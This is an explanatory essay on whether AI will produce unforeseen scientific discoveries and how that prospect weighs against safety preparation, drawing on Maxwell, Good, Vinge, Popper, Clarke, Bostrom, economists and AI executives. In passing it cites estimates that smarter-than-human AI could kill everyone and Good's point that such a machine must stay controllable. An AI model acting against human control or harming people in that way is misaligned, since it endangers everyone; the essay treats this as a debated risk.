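# Unforeseen discoveries from AI and how to weigh them against safety preparation

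## What the claim says and who disputes what

An unforeseen discovery is one whose content or use nobody had described beforehand. Radio grew out of one. In the mid-nineteenth century, physicists explained electricity and magnetism with separate laws for different phenomena. James Clerk Maxwell replaced these laws with one theory, which textbooks now give as four short equations. The equations accounted for known effects and also implied that electromagnetic waves could travel through space, including low-frequency waves that nobody had yet detected. Those waves became the basis of radio. Nobody had set out to find radio, because before the equations nobody could have said what to look for. The example comes from Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, an essay on whether today's AI could have done what Maxwell did.

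Some AI researchers and executives expect advanced AI to make discoveries of this kind, possibly many, and think they will be its greatest benefit. Others accept this promise but want safeguards and laws to come first, or at least to keep pace. The dispute covers both present and future systems. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, and Anthropic's Claude models are one example. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Most people use that word for future systems, but usage is loose. For example, KSAT's *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained to a panel in October 2026 that his children's toys face more regulation than "the literal superintelligence I work on".

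### Three claims inside "beyond imagination"

Someone who says that AI will carry science beyond imagination may mean any of three things.

The most modest claim is that AI will sooner answer posed questions, meaning problems that people have already stated. One example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed he had found a proof while working with Claude. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, published by Common Dreams, reported the claim while it was still unverified. If the proof holds up, it would be an extraordinary event in mathematics, but the statement proved would surprise nobody, because mathematicians have long known they wanted it settled. AI would have helped settle it sooner, and might have supplied a method no human had thought of.

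A bolder claim is that AI will reach known goals by routes nobody foresaw. Curing disease is the usual example. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biologist, asked what would happen in the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", which he imagined as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and running in millions of copies. His answer, quoted in Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, was that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of human progress in biology into those five to ten. The results would include prevention or treatment for nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and an end to most cancers. People have long wanted these results, but they can't say which molecule or mechanism will achieve them, or whether the cure for a given cancer will be a drug at all.

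The most ambitious claim is that AI will find concepts, uses or kinds of value that nobody had thought to want. Radio is the model, since a merchant in 1850 could wish for faster mail or a longer telegraph line, but hardly for a broadcast. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity* that it is "hard to even imagine today what we will have discovered by 2035". He then suggested solved high-energy physics, space colonies, a breakthrough in materials, and fast links between brains and computers. All of these already have names, and most have appeared in science fiction for decades. Nobody can give an advance example of something nobody has thought of, so lists like this don't support the claim. Its holders can point to history, or wait until AI produces a new concept and point to that.

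Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. An AI system that proves an old conjecture has searched well for something already described to it. A cure has to work in a living body, so success with proofs leaves most of the difficulty unsolved. A system could also produce cures for every disease on Amodei's list without introducing an idea that changed what people wanted.

A medical case from Asimov Press shows how wide the last of these gaps can be. In the mid-nineteenth century, most doctors blamed disease on bad air. The physician William Farr mapped cholera deaths across London and found that they correlated closely with low elevation, which he took as a sign that noxious vapours gathered in low places. The correlation was real, but it arose because low-lying districts were closer to the contaminated Thames. An AI trained on Farr's records might have found finer patterns,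 and it would have been useful for predicting where people would fall ill. But Farr had organised his data around air, and better predictions from the same data would not have led anyone to identify contaminated water as the cause.

The essay draws the strong conclusion from cases like this that a system trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted them perfectly but "would never have found radio". Nobody has tested this thought experiment. It best fits a program that learns to reduce its prediction errors on a dataset whose categories people chose beforehand. Developers now also train frontier models by trial and reward to solve problems, and those models can propose new measurements as well as fit old ones. The essay therefore gives a good reason not to credit AI with new concepts until it produces one, but a weaker reason to think it never will.

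These claims overlap a little. A proof of an old conjecture may need a new idea, and mathematicians may later find that the idea matters more than the theorem. The idea would then be evidence that AI can produce new concepts, while the solved conjecture would still be evidence only about AI's ability to answer questions people have already posed. Separating the claims also supports the optimist's case, because doubting that any present system could have discovered radio is no reason to doubt that it could help cure a cancer.

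### From the "last invention" to the singularity

The idea that machines might take over discovery is about as old as the computer industry. In a paper written in 1965, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

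People who quote Good often drop his condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. He also opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early. Good thus made the case for both haste and control in one of the founding texts of the subject. He thought someone would more likely than not build the machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

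Good's argument was that discovery might speed up, and he gave a reason why, but he did not argue that the results would be unimaginable. Vernor Vinge added that claim in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive progress, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought his fellow novelists had felt the effect early, as more and more of them ran into "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to work out in detail what technology might do.

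Vinge also separated two ways in which a mind could be superhuman. In weak superhumanity, a mind much like a human one runs faster. Strong superhumanity is a difference in kind, which he admitted he could not describe precisely. He asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and to consider whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to a single human insight. This distinction doesn't match the three claims, because fast human-like minds could in principle find new concepts as well as answer posed questions. Maxwell and the people who turned his waves into radio made discoveries that nobody foresaw, and they did it at ordinary human speed. Strong superhumanity matters for a more extreme possibility, that people would be unable to understand some discoveries even after a machine had made them.

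Vinge also thought that the future he couldn't predict could be bad. He counted human extinction among the possible outcomes and suggested it might not be the most frightening one. He doubted that laws could prevent any of this, because every advance in automation is so advantageous that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

The current, less literary version of the idea appears in *Import AI 477* (2026), the newsletter in which Jack Clark printed his October lecture to the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. Clark quoted Vinge, declared that the singularity had begun, and said that AI may change "the frequency with which we invent entirely new general purpose technologies". This last claim is about new concepts and uses, but his scientific examples, such as work on famous mathematical problems and AI-designed drugs in trials, concern questions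 already posed and known goals.

### Three positions, often in one head

People who expect unforeseen discoveries from AI are making a forecast. Altman is the most prominent of them, and in July 2026 Fortune (2026) quoted him describing superintelligence as "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". In the same article, Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech, dissented, saying he did not think the singularity had arrived. Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* describes the assumption behind the radical version of the forecast, that machines will soon do everything people do and "even things we cannot dream of". It then argues that the long-term value of science lies in understanding, whose benefits nobody can predict. Someone who fully accepts such a forecast could want to speed up or be terrified, so the forecast alone does not settle how fast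 to go.

The case for hurrying also holds that each year of delay does harm, because people are dying now of diseases that AI might help cure. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it. Another version of the argument is that a careful country that holds back merely hands the technology to authoritarian governments. Neither version depends on unforeseen discoveries, since known goals are enough to make delay harmful. Delaying benefits that nobody has described would add an unknown amount of harm.

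People who want safety preparation to come before advances in AI, or to keep pace with them, start from what could go wrong. They use "safety preparation" to mean the technical safeguards, tests, defences, laws and institutions that people put in place before a dangerous capability arrives or spreads. This includes alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Many of them fear an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, Common Dreams reports.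 Both estimates are personal judgements that aren't based on a record of past cases, and the gap between them suggests how little anyone can measure this risk. People can worry about what AI might do without accepting either estimate. Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the International Monetary Fund, told the AI industry in Bangkok that it might be giving humanity "the biggest gift", then compared AI to a racing car that needs barriers so that it doesn't kill people when it leaves the track, KSAT reports.

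Asking for safety preparation to come "first" is quite different from asking for it to advance "in step" with AI development. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Amodei asks for pacing, or deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development so that safety preparation can keep up. He says this does not mean halting technical progress.

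Amodei does not fit neatly into one position. In 2024 he wrote that most people underestimate how radical the benefits could be, that the effects of powerful AI would probably be even less predictable than those of earlier technologies, and that he focused on the risks because they were all that stood in the way of a good future. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was deeply unclear whether its institutions were mature enough to use it. By September he was predicting cures for most major diseases within five to ten years and, a few paragraphs later, calling on the industry to slow down. These views are consistent, because the more someone expects from AI, the more they stand to lose if it goes badly and the more they give up with each year of delay. Which consideration matters more depends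 on how large the danger is and how much of it a delay would remove, and expecting large benefits does not answer either question.

Amodei, Altman and Clark also help run companies that sell frontier models. Amodei has conceded that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise AI's benefits, and he reports that when Anthropic warns about the dangers, critics accuse it of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. Suspicion of both the praise and the warnings is fair, and it is a reason to check claims by company leaders against evidence that their companies did not produce, where such evidence exists.

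## The case that the greatest discoveries cannot be described in advance

The main arguments for expecting discoveries that nobody can describe beforehand come from people who were not selling AI systems. Karl Popper argued from logic, the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke from history, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom from the limits of the human mind. Only the historical argument can be checked against records, which give it mixed support.

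### Nobody can have tomorrow's knowledge today

Popper, a philosopher of science, wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against theories, Marxism among them, whose followers claim to know the laws of history and to foretell its next stage. His preface sets out the argument in five steps, which the essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* reproduces. In paraphrase:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
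2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no scientific theory of historical development from which to predict it.
5. So historicism, which aims at such predictions, collapses.

Nearly all of the argument depends on step 2. Popper found it convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had worked out what the internet was and how to run it, the internet would have been known in 1957 and nobody could have discovered it later. Popper conceded that this was not a proof. In 1982 he published a longer argument, which he said showed that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. If so, a superintelligence would be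 surprised by some of its own discoveries. Hamid, in *Science with ASI*, expects the same because he believes the universe holds endless questions, though he admits he can't prove it.

Popper's conclusion applies only to the content of a discovery. People can often predict that someone will make a discovery, or what it will be for, without knowing its content. In 1961 American engineers could reasonably expect to reach the Moon within a decade, though they had yet to learn much of what the trip would require. Popper said that he had ruled out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge affects it. He accepted that economists could predict that certain developments would follow under certain conditions.

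Popper's argument covers trivial discoveries as well as great ones. Every new melting point a chemist records was once knowledge that nobody had. A century in which scientists learned nothing but melting points would fit his reasoning as well as the century that produced radio and antibiotics. He gives a reason to expect new knowledge, but anyone who claims that it will be momentous needs another argument.

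According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper thought that nobody could plan adequately for unexpected advances in knowledge or for their effects on society. He therefore opposed grand schemes and preferred to tackle one social problem at a time, so that people could notice unintended harm and correct it.

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford and an admirer of Popper, drew a much more hopeful conclusion. His premise in *The Beginning of Infinity* is that if the laws of physics permit something, only ignorance of how to do it can prevent it, and that only those laws limit the creation of knowledge. It follows that people could end any evil that physics does not make unavoidable, if they learned enough. When the journalist John Horgan asked him whether world peace was possible, Deutsch said yes, because war is an evil and "all evils are due to lack of knowledge",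 as Horgan reports in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*.

In the passage headed *The Principle of Optimism*, Deutsch calls optimism "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success", and says that people fail because they did not know enough in time. For example, a patient can die of a disease that physics would have allowed doctors to cure if they had known how. The principle depends on a very broad sense of "knowledge". When a government knows how to feed a starving province and chooses not to, Deutsch has to say that it lacked moral or political knowledge. He is willing to say so, but then it is hard to think of any failure that would count against the principle. He adds to Popper a reason to want new knowledge, since the supply of solvable problems is enormous, but he offers no way of telling which of them anyone will solve, or when.

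### What past generations missed

Clarke gave the best-known version of the argument from history in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In a chapter reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), he asked readers to consider how much of their own technology would have baffled the keenest scientists of 1900. In effect, he argued that because previously unknown facts have repeatedly changed what was possible, and nothing suggests that the present is different, the future will depend partly on facts that nobody now knows.

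Several major discoveries were unforeseen or seemed impossible beforehand. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people could never learn what the stars are made of. Within fifty years of his death, astronomers were finding out with the spectroscope, an instrument that identifies chemical elements by the light they give off or absorb. Before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, even the most daring forecasters had not suggested looking inside a living body. A physicist in 1890 would have dismissed the idea that two lumps of metal, suddenly brought together, could release the energy of ten thousand tons of coal, and could have explained why it seemed impossible.

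Clarke called mistakes like Comte's failures of imagination, in which a forecaster reasons properly from the known facts but the vital fact is still undiscovered. In a failure of nerve, the facts are available but the forecaster won't accept what they imply. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017) reprints Clarke's examples of failures of nerve. The astronomer Simon Newcomb declared that people could not fly long distances by any known means, at about the time the Wright brothers were fitting an engine to a pair of wings. In 1941 another astronomer, J. W. Campbell, calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke put the right figure at about one ton, and noted that Campbell could have found the correct results in work that the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard had published years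 before.

Failures of nerve are poor evidence that the future is unimaginable. When forecasters dismissed aeroplanes and Moon rockets, other people had already imagined them in detail and worked out much of the engineering. Clarke thought failures of nerve were more common than failures of imagination. If he was right, forecasters have usually erred by dismissing something that somebody had already described.

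Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, is a harder case. In September 1933 he told a meeting of the British Association in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Clarke counted this as a failure of imagination, because Rutherford had not allowed for a nuclear reaction that released more energy than it took to start. But Clarke went too far when he added that no scientist could ever have predicted the atomic bomb or the reactor. H. G. Wells had put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. The physicist Leo Szilard, by his own later account, read a newspaper report of Rutherford's speech and soon afterwards thought of a chain reaction, in which each neutron that strikes a nucleus frees more neutrons to strike others. Szilard did not know of an element that would behave this way. Chemists in Berlin split uranium at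 the end of 1938, and four years later physicists ran the first reactor in Chicago. Nobody had foreseen that uranium would work, though the bomb and the chain reaction had both been imagined years earlier.

Clarke also drew up lists of "expected" and "unexpected" inventions. *Welcome to the Future* gives the expected ones as including submarines, telephones and robots, along with immortality, teleportation and communication with the dead. The unexpected ones included electronics and carbon dating. Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, notes that Clarke seems to have used no data. Clarke simply asked whether someone like Leonardo da Vinci or Benjamin Franklin would have understood how the invention worked. Kelly suspects that people expect the inventions they can picture, which would explain why devices that rely on invisible forces, such as radar, surprised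 people so much. The test spans centuries, though, and an invention that would have baffled Franklin might have been common knowledge among engineers ten years before anyone built it.

### A list made beforehand

Clarke chose his cases because they had surprised people, so they can't show how often forecasters succeed. A fairer test starts from a list written in advance. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurologist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published one in *The Year 2000* (1967), naming 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) checked how many had arrived.

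Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes how eight judges with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities independently rated every forecast on a five-point scale. Forecasts that had come true received a 1 ("Bingo") if they were remarkable and a 2 if they were good. A 3 meant "not yet", a 4 meant "just wrong", and a 5 ("What?") meant the judge wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright averaged the eight ratings for each forecast and counted it as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45 of the 100 passed. The judges differed greatly over how many had come true and agreed least about vaguely worded items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

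Accuracy varied widely by subject. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, including health, materials, defence, and infrastructure and transport. Forecasts about computers and communication were the most accurate, at about 80% correct. The judges ranked cheap high-capacity communication and the pervasive use of computers in business among the best forecasts. They placed human hibernation for months at a time and the use of nuclear explosives for mining near the bottom.

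The gap probably exists because computing was already improving at a steady rate. Gordon Moore had pointed out in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and a forecaster in 1967 only had to assume that similar growth would continue. Popper warned that a trend is not a law and can stop when conditions change, but this one continued for decades, slowing only a little, and the forecasters who relied on it did well. Their success is a weak reason to trust forecasts about medicine, where Kahn and Wiener had no such trend to follow. Predictions that AI will cure most diseases involve both computing, where past forecasters did best, and medicine, where they did noticeably worse.

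Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser thinks they probably meant this literally, because they followed the list with 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they accepted odds of up to five to one in favour. Those odds imply a probability of about 83%, so Kahn and Wiener must have thought the first hundred were even more likely. Muehlhauser adds that nobody polled other experts in 1967, so it is hard to know whether the 45 hits were impressive or just safe guesses.

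"Unimaginable" is often too strong a word, since two men writing 33 years ahead described dozens of innovations that later appeared. But their score doesn't measure how much they missed, because a forecaster could get all 100 items right and still leave out the most important invention of the century. Albright's judges counted the forecasts that failed, whereas the argument from history is about important developments that nobody forecast.

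*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of the American predictions it examined had come true or were on their way to doing so. Expertise in the technology made no difference to accuracy, but predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Kelly recalls Clarke making a similar point about cars. Anyone could imagine a carriage without a horse, but it was hard to foresee the vast parking lots and drive-through restaurants that came with it. If that holds for AI, people are more likely to misjudge how a new discovery will affect their lives than to be astonished that it exists.

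### Theories nobody had thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford has applied the historical argument to scientific theories. Scientists often rule out one explanation after another and accept the one that remains, which works only if the right explanation was among those they considered. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, traces this worry to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked whether anyone would dare to assert "that no other hypothesis is imaginable".

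In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Stanford built his case on nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin, for instance, supposed that every part of a parent's body throws off particles that collect in the reproductive cells. On Stanford's reading, Darwin never considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both had grown from the same hereditary material. Stanford thinks scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of serious alternatives that the evidence of their own day already supported reasonably well. Comte couldn't have known what stars are made of without a spectroscope, whereas Stanford's scientists had much of the evidence they needed but lacked the idea. An AI that was good at proposing hypotheses might therefore find such theories in data that people already hold.

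Two other philosophers, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber, replied that modern scientists may escape the problem together even if no individual can, because scientific communities are now much larger and better connected. Stanford (2015) answered in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* that the problem has grown worse. Gentleman amateurs like Darwin could pursue whatever interested them, but professional scientists depend on colleagues' approval for their jobs and, since the Second World War, for their grants. He cites an experiment in which reviewers rated invented studies of conventional medical treatments higher than studies of unorthodox ones, even when the evidence was equally strong. This is good evidence that reviewers are hard on strange ideas, but weaker evidence that fewer people have such ideas than in 1850. Stanford's claim that scientists still overlook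 good theories is much safer than his claim that they overlook more than they used to.

*Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* disputes his further claim that unconceived theories are the most serious challenge to scientific realism, which is roughly the view that successful theories are close to the truth. A forecaster doesn't need to settle that dispute, because the existence of such theories is enough to guarantee some surprises. But a new theory need not bring new uses. Einstein replaced Newton's account of gravity more than a century ago, and engineers still plot most of a spacecraft's course with Newton's equations.

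### Thoughts no human can have

Other people later thought of the theories that Stanford's scientists missed, but Bostrom argues that some thoughts and experiences may be closed to everyone with a human brain. In "Transhumanist Values", an essay from the early 2000s, he starts with chimpanzees, which can't understand what it is like to be human or what humans get out of philosophy. Human brains also evolved and have limits, so the thoughts, feelings and activities open to humans are presumably a tiny part of those that are possible. Some of the rest may be extremely valuable, so the best things a mind could have may include some that no living person can picture.

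Bostrom argues that something can be valuable to people who can't want it. He draws on the philosopher David Lewis, who held that a thing is a value for you if you would want to want it, were you fully acquainted with it and thinking clearly. A child bored by string quartets may love them at forty, and on Lewis's account they were valuable to the child all along. Bostrom dramatised the idea in *Letter from Utopia* (2007), in which a future being writes to present-day humans about how good life has become. In the 2010 version, the being introduces himself as "one of your possible futures". He can't convey what his life is like, and says that to share it "you need to acquire new capacities".

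Deutsch disagrees in part, arguing in *The Beginning of Infinity* that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain, given enough time and memory. If he is right, a superintelligence could make discoveries faster than human scientists but could not have a theory they were unable to understand. He would accept that Vinge's fast human-like mind is possible, but not the one that differs in kind. Nobody has found a way to settle the matter. Even if Deutsch is right, his claim is only about explanations, while Bostrom's is also about experiences. A zoologist can explain how a bat navigates by echoes without ever experiencing what the bat senses.

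The chimpanzee comparison gives fair support to the idea that human minds have limits, but little to the hope that what lies beyond those limits is good. A mind capable of joys that no human can feel might also be capable of new kinds of misery, and people who can't imagine either have no way to compare them.

### Size, timing and value

Popper, Clarke and Stanford give good reasons to expect surprises whenever knowledge grows quickly, and if AI makes it grow faster, there should be more of them. None of the three offers a way to estimate how large the surprises will be.

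The arguments are also a poor guide to when discoveries will come, as Clarke's own examples show. Charles Babbage worked out the principles of the computer in the early nineteenth century, but about a hundred years passed before electronics made the machine practical. The first nuclear reactor came only four years after the discovery of fission, and Clarke guessed that without the pressure of war the work might have taken most of a century. The speed depended on money, urgency and what other engineers could already build.

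This reasoning applies equally to good and bad surprises, so people who fear AI can also use it to predict harms that nobody has described. A single discovery often brings both benefits and harms. Within weeks of Röntgen's announcement, doctors were using X-rays to find broken bones and bullets. Thomas Edison's assistant Clarence Dally tested X-ray tubes on his own hands for years and died of cancer in 1904.

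## The case for speed, and what slows discovery down

The case for speed starts from economists' finding that each new advance takes more researchers than the last. If AI systems can do research, they could make up the shortage. The weakest step in this argument is from more thinking to more results, because much of the time spent on research goes to things other than thinking.

### More researchers, less from each

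Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb documented the problem in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which the American Economic Review published in 2020. They wrote growth as a product:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If growth holds steady while the number of researchers climbs, each researcher must be contributing less. The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. Manufacturers kept doubling the number of components on a chip about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper found similar declines in the productivity of research on crop yields and in parts of medicine. For the American economy as a whole, it estimated that research productivity had halved about every 13 years since the 1930s.

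The formula measures growth in percentages, which makes the decline look steeper than some other measures would. A chip engineer today adds far more components in a year than one did in 1971, yet still counts as less productive. But keeping incomes growing at the old rate still requires ever more researchers, and the supply of people is finite.

Clark used this slowdown as the starting point of his October 2026 lecture in Bangkok. Economists disagree about its cause, which affects how much AI could help. One explanation is that scientists found the easy ideas first. Another is that research took in less able people as it expanded. Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, cites a 2024 paper in which Ekerdt and Wu estimated that this effect lowered the average ability of American researchers by 37 to 53%. Smith also mentions the "burden of knowledge", meaning that scientists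 now have to learn so much to reach the edge of their field that they have less of their career left for new research.

If diluted talent and long training explain much of the decline, AI could reverse it, because developers can train a system once and then run as many copies as they have chips for. If the easy discoveries are gone, extra researchers would still help, but each batch would achieve less than the one before.

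### Amodei's returns to intelligence

*Machines of Loving Grace* is probably the most careful attempt to work out how much could be achieved with greater intelligence. Amodei borrows the economic idea of a limiting factor. A laboratory that is waiting for mice to grow old gains little by hiring cleverer staff, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring pilots. He therefore asks how much being smarter would help with each task, and how soon. Five things can get in the way: the slowness of the physical world, missing data, the complexity of some systems, human institutions, and the laws of physics. He thinks all but the last will loosen with time as clever researchers look for ways around them, perhaps by learning from cells in a dish what they once had to learn from live animals.

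He bases his figure for biology on an estimate that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these few discoveries drive more than half of all progress in the field. With many more talented researchers, he thinks, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often, though he calls that number a guess. At ten times the usual rate, five to ten years would produce 50 to 100 years of progress. He is very sceptical that anyone could fit a century of biology into a single year, because some experiments must be done in sequence and each takes time.

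The argument depends almost entirely on the tenfold figure, and he gives several reasons for it. The same few people often make more than one of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries came years later than they could have, and many began as small projects that nobody thought promising, so ingenuity seems to have been scarcer than money. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

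These reasons are weaker than they look. A scientist who has made one great discovery gets grants, students and collaborators, all of which help with the next. Amodei's example of a late discovery is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He says biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. But in 1987 Japanese researchers reported only an odd stretch of repeated DNA in a bacterium. Biologists didn't show by experiment that such repeats belong to an immune defence until 2007, and in 2012 others showed how to aim that defence at DNA of their choosing. Biologists therefore spent most of the 25 years finding out what CRISPR was. Smarter researchers might have chosen the right experiments sooner, but they would still have had to run them.

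Some readers find Amodei too cautious. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that he gives no reason why AI should stay only slightly above the best humans for five to ten years. Amodei had partly answered this in a footnote, where he says he expects AI to help build better AI, but with less effect than people imagine, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

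### Armies of scientists

Smith's October 2026 essay adds three ways AI could speed up discovery. Until now the number of scientists has depended on births and graduate schools, but a company that owns AI researchers can add more by building data centres. These researchers don't need decades of training, and they can work on thousands of questions in parallel. If their discoveries raise incomes, societies can afford to build even more of them.

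Smith also expects AI to remove what he calls the theory bottleneck, or at least to make the step from experimental result to explanation ten times faster. He points to recent AI solutions of open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. Finally, an AI system can read the whole scientific literature, spot work that somebody has already done, and apply a method from one field in another whose specialists had never heard of it.

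The theory bottleneck is the least convincing of these, on Noahpinion's own evidence. Smith writes that theorising is usually the short part of the cycle. James Watson and Francis Crick needed about a year to work out DNA's shape once they had the data, so an AI that did it in an afternoon would have saved biology only about a year. It would save far more in a subject like quantum theory, which took physicists decades to complete. Smith concedes that scientists may still have to supply some of the open-ended conceptual thinking, possibly for a long time, though he would bet against it. His forecast also assumes that civilisation survives, since a golden age of science could turn into "a golden age of bioterrorism".

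Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* reports that Clark asked an audience in Bangkok to imagine hundreds or thousands of copies of him running at once. He predicted that every human scientist would come to supervise a team of experts like this. His best measured evidence was that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years, though ten times as much code need not bring ten times the results. He also said that AI systems increasingly operate laboratory equipment by themselves, which is more directly relevant to biology because experiments take up so much of the time there.

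### The $44 trillion scenario

The figure reporters picked up from Clark's lecture was that American GDP, now a little over $30 trillion, could reach $44 trillion by 2030. It comes from the most extreme of three scenarios that Anthropic's economists modelled. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) attaches no probability to any of them. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* puts 2030 GDP in that scenario 32.4% above what it would be without AI. Clark's increase of "almost 50%" is larger because he compared 2030 with today, and so included growth that would have happened anyway.

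According to Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), Clark said that growth on this scale would require new industries and inventions. In the model it requires almost none, because nearly all the extra output comes from machines doing existing office and professional work more cheaply. Korinek and colleagues, following estimates by Bloom and his co-authors, assume that the stock of ideas eventually rises in proportion to research spending raised to the power of about 0.35. Permanently doubling research spending would therefore add about 27% to the stock of ideas, and the gain would take decades to build up. By 2030, even in the extreme scenario, the stock is 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI, because research "remains bottlenecked by physical tasks".

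The economists say this is probably a lower bound, because they left out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up. Anthropic says that more than one outside reviewer thought the model might understate how much AI could speed up technology, while others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Either way, the scenario is poor evidence for a surge of discovery, because it reaches 15% growth with hardly any new discoveries.

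Other economists expect much less growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists on average gave a 14% probability to a scenario of very rapid AI progress by 2030. In their central forecast, American GDP reaches $43.7 trillion only in 2050, though the two GDP figures may use different price levels.

### Deaths during the delay

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, makes a fierce moral argument for speed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He writes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented, had it not been blocked, are "a form of murder". Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, argues that most people alive today will die of disease or old age unless medicine improves enormously within their lifetimes, so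 a long delay could deprive them of their only chance of avoiding this.

Andreessen's comparison with murder goes too far, because people usually distinguish killing someone from failing to hurry a rescue that might not have worked. But the argument doesn't depend on the comparison. If a cure works and arrives a year late, the people it would have saved during that year are a real loss, even though nobody can name them beforehand.

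Andreessen also holds that knowledge is the best protection against danger, including danger that technology creates. People invented vaccines in response to pandemics, for example, and he believes that more technology can solve any material problem, natural or man-made. This is close to Deutsch's optimism. A good deal of history supports this view, but knowledge only protects people if the defence arrives before the damage becomes irreversible, and general progress doesn't guarantee that it will.

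How many lives delay would cost depends on how much AI would really shorten the wait for treatments.

### Seven years of trials

Suppose a new drug takes 12 years to reach patients, with five years of laboratory work and seven years of human trials. If AI made the laboratory work instantaneous, the drug would still take seven years, so the whole process would be 12 ÷ 7, or about 1.7 times as fast. A smarter AI wouldn't improve this, because the laboratory time would already be zero. For the process to be ten times as fast, the trials would have to shrink from seven years to about 14 months.

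Amodei thinks something like that is possible. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and trials need many patients to tell so small an effect from chance. As a rule of thumb, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many patients. He expects drugs that work very well to get through faster, citing the mRNA COVID vaccines, which by his count were approved in nine months. He assumes a delay of about one year per drug, close to the 14 months in the example.

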